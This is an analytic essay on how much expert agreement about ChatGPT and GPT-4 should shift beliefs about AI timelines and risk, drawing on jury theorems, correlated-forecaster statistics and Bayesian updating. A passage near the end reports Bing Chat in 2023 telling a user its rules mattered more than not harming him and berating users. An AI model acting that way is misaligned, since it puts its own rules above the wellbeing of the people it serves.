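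A second event helps most. If ten experts agree about one event and ten others agree about another, and the two events would mislead for unrelated reasons, we can multiply the ceilings. In the example that gives 4 × 4 = 16, which raises a 25% belief to 84%. Twenty experts can therefore provide much stronger evidence when they are split between two events than when they all look at one.

Truly unrelated evidence is hard to find, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. Something in the patient's physiology might spoil all the tests at once, so Condorcet's jury theorem may not apply even though each test adds new information rather than a new interpretation of old information. The worry is stronger for ChatGPT and GPT-4 because they came from one company and one line of models, so anything that made the first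 a poor guide to the future would probably do the same to the second.

### When most experts misread the event

A large group can reach the ceiling under favourable conditions. One is that each expert is more likely than not to match the ideal reading, whatever the evidence is. That seems optimistic for a kind of system nobody had seen before. People are used to judging a speaker's intelligence by fluency, so a program that writes fluently might fool most experts in the same way.

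A later result, Dietrich and Spiekermann's Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem, drops the assumption. It requires only that jurors do well more often than they do badly. Some situations favour correct judgement, and in others most jurors go wrong. A larger jury is still more reliable than a smaller one, but as the jury grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the situation is favourable, plus half the probability that it's neutral.

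In the example, suppose there is a 10% chance that most experts misread the event in the same direction, and that this chance is the same whether or not the event is misleading. A very large majority is then right 74% of the time, by reading a good event correctly (72%) or a misleading one incorrectly (2%). The ratio it can supply drops from 4 to 2.85, so on these assumptions the whole field provides only as much evidence as a single expert with p = 0.9.

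This kind of failure is hard to detect from inside the group, because we would see widespread agreement with or without it. It helps to consult people with different habits of thought, such as a linguist as well as a computer scientist, even though they have all seen the same chatbot. They can't correct for a misleading event, but they may not all misread it in the same way.

### The effective number of sources

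Statisticians have another way to discount experts who agree. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent sources would be as informative as a larger number of dependent ones. They considered numerical estimates, such as forecasts of next year's sales, especially those whose errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve.

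The reasoning goes through the variance of the errors, which is their average squared size if nobody is biased. When n experts make unrelated errors of the same typical size, averaging their estimates divides the variance by n. If the errors correlate, the gain is smaller. Write ρ (the Greek letter rho) for the correlation, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging now divides the variance by only

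effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

so the n experts are worth that many independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, two experts count as 1.33, ten as 1.82 and a hundred as 1.98. No crowd is ever worth more than two. In general the limit is 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler called such limits "remarkably low", and Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, agreed that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

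High correlations between experts are common. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages it sold each year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, so by the formula, they are equivalent to 1.6 independent experts. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, which put the limit at about 1.3, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, which put it between 1.0 and 1.2. These figures probably understate the number of independent errors. The correlations measure how closely the forecasts agree, and good forecasters agree partly because they are all close to the truth.

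Assessing the experts of 2023 takes both this formula and the ceiling, because they measure different things and can give very different results. The formula's effective number compares a group with one of its own members, while the ceiling measures how strongly the group can support a claim, regardless of the members' individual quality.

The example with a = 0.8 shows how much this matters. ρ is the correlation between two experts' errors, given the truth.

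| Chance of matching the ideal reading | Ratio from one expert | ρ | Limit of the effective number | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.27 | 0.03 | 38 | 4 |
| 75% | 1.86 | 0.18 | 5.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.85 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 4 |

Perfect readers always agree, so under the formula any number of them are equivalent to one expert, whose reading already gives the full ratio of 4. Poor readers disagree a lot, so a large crowd of them is equivalent to 38 independent experts, but their combined ratio still can't exceed 4. In Broomell and Budescu's model, too, an expert's judgements correlate less with those of other experts when they contain more random error.

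So we can't estimate the effective number from how much experts disagree and then multiply that many likelihood ratios together. With p = 0.75, this would give 1.86 to the power of 5.7, or about 34 instead of 4. Clemen and Winkler's formula is for the precision of an average, not for multiplying ratios.

Broomell and Budescu also find that adding judges typically increases a group's effectiveness faster than adding cues, their term for pieces of information. This can be reconciled with Dietrich and List's result if effectiveness means improvement over a single judge. In Broomell and Budescu's model, more cues make the judges agree more, so the group gains less over any single judge, even if every judge is now better informed.

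Broomell and Budescu also describe work by Robin Hogarth, who showed in 1978 that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be better than adding the one with the best individual record. Among the experts of 2023, a weak correlation with the rest could mean that an expert knew something GPT-4 didn't reveal, in which case their opinion can take us past the ceiling. But it could also mean that they misjudged what GPT-4 could do, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

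## What an expert adds for someone who has used ChatGPT too

ChatGPT was free, so someone who read Hinton's warning in May 2023 might have spent the winter trying the system he was warning about. If he based his warning only on what he saw in ChatGPT and GPT-4, it isn't obvious why it should change that person's mind.

An expert could still interpret the same evidence better than an ordinary user, have more evidence, or both. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, borrow the term "analyst" expertise for the first advantage and "database" expertise for the second. Only database expertise violates premise 3 of the argument for discounting, which holds that the experts' opinions depend on the truth only through the event.

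### A better reading of the same event

The table uses the earlier example, in which an event misleads one time in five, experts match the ideal reading 75% of the time, and a user starts by giving the claim a 25% chance. We assume that an ordinary user matches the ideal reading only 60% of the time, and that users and experts make unrelated mistakes. The table shows how strongly different users should believe the claim on their own, after one expert says that the event favours it, and after enough experts agree to leave no doubt about the ideal reading.

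| User | Alone | After one expert | After very many experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not looked at GPT-4 | 25% | 38% | 57% |
| Tried it and was unimpressed | 21% | 33% | 57% |
| Tried it and was impressed | 30% | 43% | 57% |
| Always matches the ideal reading, and was impressed | 57% | 57% | 57% |

An expert adds about as much for someone who has tried GPT-4 as for someone who hasn't. Only the user in the last row can ignore the experts, and few people have reason to think they can judge a new kind of machine that well. But experts can't get anyone above 57%, because their skill only helps the user see what the event shows.

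*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) reaches a similar result with an example about two meteorologists who study the same data. The data supports either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. Each meteorologist is 75% confident that it supports 60%, so each reports a 55% chance. When they learn that they agree, they should become 90% confident that they have read the data correctly, which raises the chance of rain to 58%. Eight more meteorologists who agree would bring it close to 60%, the highest chance the data could support. Someone who treated the ten reports as separate evidence about the rain itself would arrive at 88%.

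The limit disappears when the shared evidence settles the question. Easwaran and colleagues take an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. They all see the same total, which determines the right answer, so they can only go wrong in the arithmetic. If their mistakes are independent, their agreement counts just as it would if each had separate evidence.

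Enough competent testers could settle some questions about GPT-4 almost beyond doubt, such as whether it could write a working computer program. They couldn't settle the speed claim this way, because even a perfect account of what GPT-4 could do in March 2023 left the next twenty years uncertain. An expert's skill therefore helps most in judging what the system could do, and users could check much of that for themselves.

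### Evidence that the user lacks

Premise 3 fails for an expert who knows something relevant that the public event didn't reveal. The clearest case is a researcher who had seen unreleased models. It favoured the speed claim if a laboratory's next model was already far better than GPT-4, and counted against it if that model had cost ten times as much and was barely better. An outsider couldn't have learned either fact from using ChatGPT.

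Early access to GPT-4 lost most of its value as evidence on 14 March 2023, when the model was released and everyone else could see much the same thing. If an early user gave a warning in May, it was mostly an interpretation of public evidence. Early access remained valuable only for what the release didn't show, such as how the model behaved before its final training.

Specialists also knew that ChatGPT's basic design had been public for years and that larger networks and more data accounted for much of the progress. An ordinary user might have supposed that it rested on a recent scientific breakthrough. Knowing otherwise could reasonably make specialists expect more progress soon, since companies can plan to build larger networks without having to wait for a breakthrough.

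But almost every specialist already knew this, even though it was news to the user, so the first specialist to explain it gives the user new evidence and the second repeats it. It raises the limit on what the experts can show the user only once, however many of them rely on it. Ten experts are much better than one only if each knows something the other nine don't.

### Counting the event once

Suppose ten experts do have such evidence. They all start by giving the speed claim a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. The event has a likelihood ratio of 4, and all ten read it perfectly, which raises them to 57%. Each also has a piece of private evidence, unrelated to what the others have, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which raises them to 61.5%. They tell the public only that final number.

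A user who also started at 25% and has read the event correctly is at 57% before hearing from them. To combine everything, the user should count the event once and each private piece once:

new odds = 1/3 × 4 × 1.2¹⁰ = 8.3

That is a belief of 89%, much higher than any expert reported. Each private piece of evidence is weak, but the ten together have a likelihood ratio of 6.2, so they are stronger evidence than ChatGPT and GPT-4 were.

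| Method | What it does with the evidence | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Average the ten reports | Counts the event fully and each private piece at about a tenth | 61.5% |
| Separate the shared part from the private parts | Counts everything once | 89% |
| Multiply the ten reported odds together | Counts the event ten times, and also the 25% starting point | 99% |
| Multiply the ten changes of view together | Counts the event ten times | 99.99995% |

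Researchers who study how to combine forecasts call this the shared-information problem. Evidence that everyone has affects every report, while evidence that only one person has affects only one, so averaging the reports gives the private evidence too little weight. Multiplying the reports keeps the private evidence but counts the shared evidence again with each report.

The right answer lies outside the range of the reports, which Easwaran and colleagues call "synergy" and defend with another of Christensen's examples. A doctor is 97% confident of a drug dose and asks an equally good colleague to work it out separately. The colleague arrives at the same dose with 96% confidence. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident, even though someone has just confirmed the answer. Easwaran and colleagues' multiplying rule gives 99.8%, because two careful people are very unlikely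 to have made the same mistake.

Pettigrew and Weisberg use a coin that may be biased to show how averaging beliefs can discard evidence. Two people toss it twenty times each in private, and one gets five heads while the other gets fifteen. If they average their beliefs about the coin, they end up favouring two theories, that it is biased towards heads and that it is biased towards tails. But between them they have seen twenty heads in forty tosses, which points to a fair coin. Multiplying their beliefs gives that answer, as long as both began with no view about the bias.

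The rule needs a correction when people share some evidence. Easwaran and colleagues illustrate this with three friends planning a day at a Californian beach, who all know that it is sunny there 80% of the time. If two of them say "80%", the third has learned nothing, because they all started at 80%. If the two had each said "90%" after consulting separate sources, the third should go up to 95% by the corrected rule. Multiplying the three odds would give 99.7%, because it would count the Californian climate three times.

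For a user who has only the shared evidence, the correction is

new odds = reported odds multiplied together ÷ (odds from the shared evidence)ⁿ⁻¹

where n is the number of experts. In the ChatGPT example this is 1.6¹⁰ ÷ (4/3)⁹, which again comes to 8.3.

In the example, everyone who has seen GPT-4 should be at 57% on the speed claim before considering anything else. An expert who then reports 53% must have private evidence against the claim, so the report should make the user less confident, even though 53% is above 50%.

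A serious weakness of this calculation is that the user has to know how much the event alone was worth. In the next table, the ten reports stay at 61.5% and only the user's estimate of the event's worth changes.

| Assumed ratio of the event | Belief from the event alone | Implied private ratio of each expert | Belief after ten reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 1.6 | 99% |
| 4 | 57% | 1.2 | 89% |
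| 4.4 | 59% | 1.09 | 78% |
| 4.8 | 61.5% | 1 | 61.5% |
| 5.2 | 63% | 0.92 | 44% |

Nobody could estimate how strong ChatGPT and GPT-4 were as evidence precisely enough to choose between these rows. A user who slightly underestimates that strength will mistake part of everyone's reaction to the event for private evidence, and will repeat that mistake ten times. The 89% is therefore correct for an artificial problem, but an estimate for the real experts of 2023 would have a very wide margin of error.

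It would help to know where each expert started. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that people often describe how their view changed when they can't describe all the evidence that changed it. If someone says "I used to think X and now I think Y", a listener can divide the new odds by the old odds to work out how strong the evidence was. Suppose one expert moved from 10% to 35% and another from 60% to 88%. The first sounds like a sceptic and the second sounds alarmed, but the odds rose by a factor of just under 5 for both, so their evidence was about equally strong.

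Asking each expert to guess the other experts' average would also help. An expert at 61.5% would guess 61.5% if they thought everyone had the same evidence, but only slightly more than 57% if they knew that part of their evidence was private. The gap between an expert's own estimate and their guess is a rough measure of what they believe they know that others don't. The joint statements of 2023 included neither number, so a user can't calculate this gap from a list of signatories.

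Private evidence can also overlap. If five of the ten experts worked at one laboratory and five at another, and everyone at each laboratory relied on the same unreleased model, there would be only two pieces of private evidence. The right answer would be 66% instead of 89%, although all ten experts would still report 61.5%.

Conversation causes a similar problem. Suppose the ten experts meet, tell each other everything, and then each report 89%. A user who knows about the meeting should adopt 89%, since every report reflects all the evidence. Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving such reports fractional weights, so that two people who have fully pooled their views count as half a person each. They leave open whether any simple formula works for experts who have pooled only some of what they know, which is probably the usual case among researchers in the same field.

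### When a follower's opinion counts

The experts discussed so far all looked at GPT-4 themselves. Some of those who gave warnings in 2023 may have relied partly on other experts, and philosophers disagree about whether people who rely on others in this way add anything.

Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that experts may add nothing. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds nothing to what he says, even though they are exactly as reliable as he is. Likewise, a fourth person who repeats a rumour doesn't make it more credible if all four accepted it uncritically.

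Goldman's argument applies even to a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as that percentage is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. The follower's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". Premise 3 describes the experts of 2023 in nearly the same terms, with GPT-4 in the guru's place.

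Goldman thinks a second expert can add something in two ways. The second expert can reach the conclusion independently, for example through a separate experiment, or can listen to the first expert's reasons, look for objections that the first never considered, and find that they fail. He thinks we can often expect scientists to be critical of each other in this way. But he doesn't think the larger side is automatically more credible. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he would still not advise a novice to believe them, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

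By Goldman's standard, the number of people who signed a statement in 2023 matters less than the number of signers who had taken one of these two routes.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle that followers add nothing is true in general. He thinks Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and finds the examples of the guru and the rumours unconvincing. If Coady is right, we can't dismiss a signature from 2023 just because the signatory was following someone else. But Goldman's algebra is hard to fault when followers would agree equally often whether the person they follow is right or wrong, so a defence of the signatories has to show that they weren't followers of that kind.

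Lackey offers such a defence. As Barnett describes her view, a person can depend on someone else's opinion "autonomously" by assessing whether the source is reliable, watching for contrary evidence and comparing the claim with what they already believe. Lackey regards this as the minimum for a rational belief. On her view, if a researcher deferred to Hinton after concluding that he was a good judge of AI, their agreement is additional evidence. If they merely parroted him, their agreement adds nothing, but only because parroting is irrational.

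Barnett's logic exam shows how much such checking can add. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six. If Chad checks each answer he copies from her and catches half of her mistakes without introducing any of his own, his agreement raises our confidence in an answer from 83% to 91%. If he had worked separately and been as accurate as Beth, his agreement would have raised our confidence to 96%.

If Chad agrees with Beth after checking only that she is good at logic, we learn that he trusts her. That is useful unless we already knew how he rated her, in which case we could have predicted his agreement and it adds nothing. Barnett points out that Chad's good opinion of Beth would have been worth just as much if he had been ill on the day of the exam.

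This weakens Lackey's defence of the 2023 signatories who deferred to Hinton. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, so people already knew that computer scientists respected him. By May 2023, a signature that expressed only that respect added no new information. Barnett would give more weight to people who might well have disagreed, such as those who had dismissed earlier warnings from people they respected.

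He also insists that we judge independence separately for each opinion a person holds. In another version of the exam, Chad copies Beth when she is very sure and otherwise works the problem out himself. Similarly, an AI researcher could judge the speed claim from their own experiments but take the danger claim from someone else. That researcher should count as a separate source on speed, but perhaps not on danger.

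Barnett's most surprising result is that agreement between people who tend to disagree can be stronger evidence than agreement between people who are fully independent. Suppose Beth and Chad are each still right five times out of six but, perhaps because their strengths are complementary, never make a mistake on the same question, so whenever they agree, they must be right. This result seems to favour the 2023 convergence. Deep learning researchers and the rationalist community had different training and blind spots, which may be why their agreement impressed so many people.

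But the result depends on the two groups making different mistakes about this question. If GPT-4 itself was misleading, both groups would get the question wrong, even if they had rarely been wrong on the same questions before.

Barnett's test depends on what the listener knows, so some people can learn more than others from the same warning. Someone who had never seen ChatGPT could learn about both the system and the expert's judgement from an expert's alarm. Someone who had used it for months, and could have predicted that it would alarm a thoughtful specialist whether or not human-level AI was near, would learn little from hearing that it had. They would learn more from a specialist whose reaction they couldn't have predicted, such as one who knew the system well and wasn't alarmed.

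## What the capability jump was evidence for

Expert agreement based on ChatGPT and GPT-4 can't be stronger evidence than the two releases themselves, however many experts agreed. How strongly the releases support a claim depends on how much more probable such systems were by early 2023 if the claim is true than if it is false. That differs from claim to claim. It also depends on what a person already knew about language models in November 2022, because ChatGPT was less of a leap than it looked.

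### More capability or a bigger audience?

In January 2023 LeCun called ChatGPT "nothing revolutionary", though "well put together", as Carpenter reported in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'* (2023). According to Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?*, he claimed that Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar models. LeCun worked for a competitor, but Carpenter added that AI researchers generally agreed with him. GPT-3 had come out in 2020, and DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM in the spring of 2022. Before ChatGPT, developers could try OpenAI's models on a test page. According to Fast Company Middle East, Altman said the idea for a public demo came from watching how much those developers enjoyed talking to the model.

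Five days after ChatGPT launched, Leong (2022) asked an online forum whether anyone now expected human-level AI sooner, in a post titled *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?* Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, replied that GPT-3 could already do nearly everything ChatGPT did but "took more intentional wrangling". Geoffrey Miller thought the main difference was public attention.

It's hard to be sure nothing else had improved. One reader of *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) reported that an earlier OpenAI model often failed simple questions about cause and effect, such as whether a window would still break if only one of two people had thrown a rock at it. Another reader asked the same model that question and got the right answer, but tried only twice.

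OpenAI's own staff underestimated demand for ChatGPT. Willison (2023), a software developer, quotes an account of a betting pool in which employees guessed how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but one million people signed up in five days. Some employees had thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. These employees knew what the system could do, so their surprise had little to do with its abilities.

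GPT-4 was a real advance in capability. These are some of the results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023):

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LSAT, for admission to law school | about 40th percentile | about 88th |
| GRE quantitative, for admission to graduate school | about 25th percentile | about 80th |
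| GRE writing | about 54th percentile | about 54th |
| Codeforces, competitive programming | below 5th percentile | below 5th |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 36 out of 150 | 30 out of 150 |

The best MMLU score by another company's language model without special training for the test was 70.7%, from a version of Google's PaLM. So GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, was level with that model, and GPT-4 was well ahead of both. The gain in programming was less dramatic than it looks, because an elaborate procedure built around GPT-3.5 had already scored 65.8% on HumanEval.

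GPT-4 was also partly on trend. Before its training finished, OpenAI predicted how well it would do at guessing the next word, using a formula fitted to much smaller models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the model's prediction error, C is the amount of computation used in training, and c is the error that more computation would not remove. The prediction was accurate even though the smaller models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI predicted most of GPT-4's results on HumanEval in a similar way. But it conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on one task where larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

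### How much GPT-4 favoured the speed claim

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, at about 15% by 2036 and 50% by about 2050, as she recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. A straight line between those points gives about a third by 2043, the end of the speed claim's twenty years. Transformative AI and human-level AI are not quite the same thing, but a third is a reasonable starting estimate from before ChatGPT and GPT-4.

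For someone who knew about GPT-3 and PaLM at the start of 2022, a system as good as GPT-4 was likely but not certain by early 2023 if human-level AI was going to arrive by 2043. The probability was perhaps 80%, since progress might have started slowly or come from another method. If human-level AI was further away, such a system was still quite possible, at perhaps 40%, because language models might become good at exams and then stall. These estimates give a likelihood ratio of 2, so seeing GPT-4 would raise a belief in human-level AI by 2043 from a third to 50%.

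These probabilities are judgements, and someone could reasonably defend a ratio of 1.5 or 3. A ratio of 10 would be hard to defend because it would require that GPT-4 had at most a 10% chance of appearing on time if human-level AI was far off, even though models like PaLM already existed.

The likelihood ratio can be higher for someone who had not been paying attention, because that person learned about GPT-3 and everything that followed all at once in 2023. If the earlier progress also had a ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 = 4, and a belief of 33% should rise to 67%.

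In April 2022, the forecaster who wrote *Updating my AI timelines* offered to bet against people who expected transformative AI soon. By December the forecaster had changed course, partly because of ChatGPT, but attributed this to "my own prior state of ignorance" and not to major new capabilities in GPT-3.5. Earlier attempts to get GPT-3 to hold a conversation had often produced incoherent replies, and ChatGPT showed that the right prompt or some extra training could fix that. The change of mind was sensible, but it offered nothing new to anyone who already knew how to get the best out of GPT-3, so a dramatic change like this may just mean that the person was late to learn what earlier models could do.

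### Should the experts have moved earlier?

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how people who weren't worried about AI become much more worried after trying a new model. He thinks many people reacted too late. If they could have foreseen that the next model would affect them this way, they should have been more worried already.

His argument relies on a rule of probability: a person's belief today should equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a future GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They'd put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their belief today should be

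0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Carlsmith suspects that many people would put the risk of catastrophe at something like 10% today, because the future model feels abstract, and then jump to 50% when they saw it. Someone like that could predictably lose money. They might agree now that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they will sell a bet that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30. If GPT-6 did turn out that way, they would then value the bet at $50.

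People can sometimes reasonably predict which way their beliefs will move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can expect the newspaper to make them surer. The rule only limits how likely they should think a large change is. Nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their belief will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold.

We can apply the same rule to GPT-4:

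belief after the event ≤ belief before ÷ chance they gave the event

Someone who thought the speed claim had a one-in-three chance of being true, and was 90% sure that a system like GPT-4 would appear by early 2023, should have raised their probability for the claim to at most 37% when it did. An expert who went from 20% to 60% because of GPT-4 must have thought there was at most a one-in-three chance of such a system appearing by then, or else made a mistake in their reasoning before or after it appeared.

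Carlsmith counts himself among those who made a mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. Together, these estimates implied that he would feel about 92% sure things would be fine when he saw such systems. He soon more than doubled his estimate of catastrophe. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but he still felt surprised when he tried the latest ones. Similarly, someone replying to *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?* said their estimate had barely moved, but an early arrival had begun to feel "a lot more real".

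One objection is that people can see a trend without knowing whether it will continue. A reader of Carlsmith's essay recalled an argument that circulated between about 2018 and 2021. OpenAI had reported that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so the trend couldn't last, and progress might stall when it ended. People who knew the trend well thus had a respectable reason to expect it to end, although computation was in fact doubling only every six to ten months, and each unit of it produced more improvement than researchers had thought.

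The objection is right, but it is consistent with Carlsmith's rule. On the probabilities used above, someone who initially gave the speed claim a one-in-three chance of being true gave GPT-4 a 53% chance of appearing on time. Its arrival should raise their probability for the claim to 50%, and its absence should have lowered it to 14%. Weighted by their likelihood, these two results average to a third, so this person could not consistently have updated in advance. Carlsmith's criticism applies in full only to people who were nearly sure the trend would hold and still changed their views sharply when it did. Identifying which experts were in that position requires their earlier forecasts, and few of them had written any down.

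Carlsmith also describes a case in which worry should rise predictably. A boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall, and one waterfall in ten is deadly. If an expected "no waterfall" sign doesn't appear, the chance of death rises from 8% to 10%. A rise to 50% would need evidence about the size of the waterfall. Someone who thought human-level AI likely but probably safe could likewise become more worried as it got closer, but only slightly.

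### Capability is weak evidence of danger

GPT-4's exam scores were evidence of how capable AI was becoming, but they gave little evidence about whether it would lead to disaster, because a system could get the same score on a biology exam whether it was easy or hard to control.

More capable systems are indirect evidence of danger, because if human-level AI comes sooner there is less time to prepare. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if human-level AI arrives within twenty years and 10% if it takes longer. If GPT-4 raises the probability of arrival within twenty years from one third to 50%, the overall chance of catastrophe rises from 13.3% to 15%. Doubling the odds of early arrival therefore multiplies the odds of catastrophe by only about 1.15. Even certainty about early arrival would raise the chance of catastrophe no higher than 20%.

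The kind of AI that worked might also matter, but informed people drew opposite lessons from it. One commenter on *Updating my AI timelines* didn't expect human-level AI any sooner but became more worried, because he feared that systems like GPT might get close to human ability before anyone had found a more principled way to build them. One contributor to *How did you update on AI safety in 2023?* became much more optimistic about training AI to behave well in ordinary situations, because that training had worked on ChatGPT. The same contributor also thought catastrophe less likely because the public had begun to take the risk seriously, though that reason comes from how people reacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4 rather than from what the systems did.

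Bing's chatbot seemed to offer more direct evidence. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023) collects screenshots of its conversations from February 2023. The chatbot told someone who had published its instructions that "my rules are more important than not harming you". When another user asked where a new film was showing, it insisted that the year was still 2022 and told him, "You have not been a good user." The post raised the "scary hypothesis" that such behaviour is harder to train out of larger models. If so, AI would become harder to control as it improved, and Bing would be an early sign of this.

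A commenter on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* offered the more mundane explanation that Bing was a version of GPT-4 put together in a hurry, without the training on people's ratings that had made ChatGPT polite. The commenter later added that this had been confirmed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had also leaned toward a mundane explanation in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* He guessed that the chatbot was "acting out a kind of story it's seen before" and that the problem might be easy to fix, though he had no access to Bing and was relying on tweets and articles.

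If a missing training step explains the outbursts, they are only weak evidence that advanced AI can't be controlled. If their chance was, say, 80% in a world where it can be controlled and 90% in one where it can't, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. Karnofsky was more disturbed that outsiders had to guess at the explanation: "You just don't know what you just made." That is a better argument for the danger claim, but it was equally true of GPT-3, and specialists knew it. He also warned that making a chatbot polite could falsely reassure people.

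If both effects are taken at full strength, the combined ratio is 1.15 × 1.1, or just under 1.3, which would raise a 13% belief in the danger claim to about 16%. ChatGPT's good behaviour is evidence against the claim, so the true ratio could easily be 1.

### What the releases showed about racing

The policy claim that governments should act is partly a judgement about values, so it has no likelihood ratio of its own. But many arguments for it depend on the factual premise that competition makes companies release AI systems before they know how those systems will behave. The event was better evidence for this premise than for the claims about speed or danger.

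Carlsmith mentions that Google declared a "Code Red" over AI and that Microsoft's chief executive announced, "the race starts today". Executives say such things for effect, so the companies' actions are more informative. Willison's *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* describes a complaint posted on Microsoft's own forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. A user in India had been testing a new Bing chat mode, which called him "either ignorant or stubborn" and itself "perfect and superior". Eleven weeks later Microsoft unveiled the new Bing with the same fault, having either missed the warning or decided to go ahead anyway.

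Before ChatGPT, fear of embarrassment had held some companies back. Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days of criticism in the autumn of 2022, and Carpenter notes that observers thought Google was moving slowly because it had more reputation to lose. ChatGPT's success suggested that such caution could leave a company behind its competitors.

The competition had begun earlier, though. On 1 October 2022 Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that he wanted to make a release "before Stability or someone else does", referring to a rival AI company. He added that the release would make it harder for new competitors to get funding. The email, which Willison reproduces, became public only in 2026 through a lawsuit between Musk and Altman, so outside experts couldn't have used it in 2023.

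There is also some evidence of restraint, since OpenAI probably finished GPT-4 about six months before announcing it. Bill Gates watched an OpenAI model get the top mark on a biology exam in September 2022, and GPT-4 later got that mark while GPT-3.5 did not. Allowing for that delay, we might put the chance of seeing a launch like Bing's at 60% if competition overrides caution and 20% if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 3. The launch supports rules about testing before release, but it bears on extinction only if the danger claim is true for other reasons.

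### How the event could have misled people

Fluent language is easy to mistake for understanding. Willison gives the example of Bing, which invented financial figures when it compared companies and stated them with complete confidence. Sceptics often cited Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner's face for cues.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocked that comparison in *On overexcitable children*. He quotes Gates's account of the biology exam, in which the model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right, and adds sarcastically, "Just another rube who's been duped by Clever Hans." Aaronson has a point, because fluency alone can't produce that score on questions with four possible answers.

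Exam scores could mislead in other ways. OpenAI put GPT-4's most famous result, on the bar exam, in around the top 10%. Martinez (2023), as summarised in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), compared GPT-4 with more representative groups. He placed it at the 68th percentile of people who sat the July exam and the 45th percentile of qualified lawyers. On the written parts, it was at the 15th percentile among qualified lawyers.

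A model's training data may also have included exam questions. OpenAI said it had found some overlap, rescored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. But it published no details of the training data, citing the "competitive landscape", so outsiders couldn't check. *Caveat Lector* (2024) calls GPT-4's performance "unquestionably impressive" but adds that passing the bar exam once gives little idea of how a model would handle real legal problems. The exam works for people because someone who can pass it usually has the other skills a lawyer needs. That inference is unsafe for a machine, since GPT-4 got the top mark on nine Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit, and still ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming.

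The timing of the releases also misled people. The model behind ChatGPT existed in early 2022 and GPT-4 probably existed by September, so the jump from the bottom 10% of bar exam candidates to the top 10% took closer to half a year, which is still fast. A newspaper reader could easily have concluded that it happened in a single winter.

All of these problems make impressive headlines more likely even if human-level AI is far off. If they raise that probability from 40% to 55%, the ratio for the speed claim falls from 2 to about 1.5.

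### What came after

Later AI systems can provide new evidence, whereas a new essay about GPT-4 only reinterprets what was already available. A test score from 2025 counts as a new observation because even someone who knew everything about GPT-4 could not have worked it out. The score's likelihood ratio must still account for the earlier capability jump, since the same companies used related methods and people had come to expect progress.

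Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted where AI would be by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared their forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
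| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

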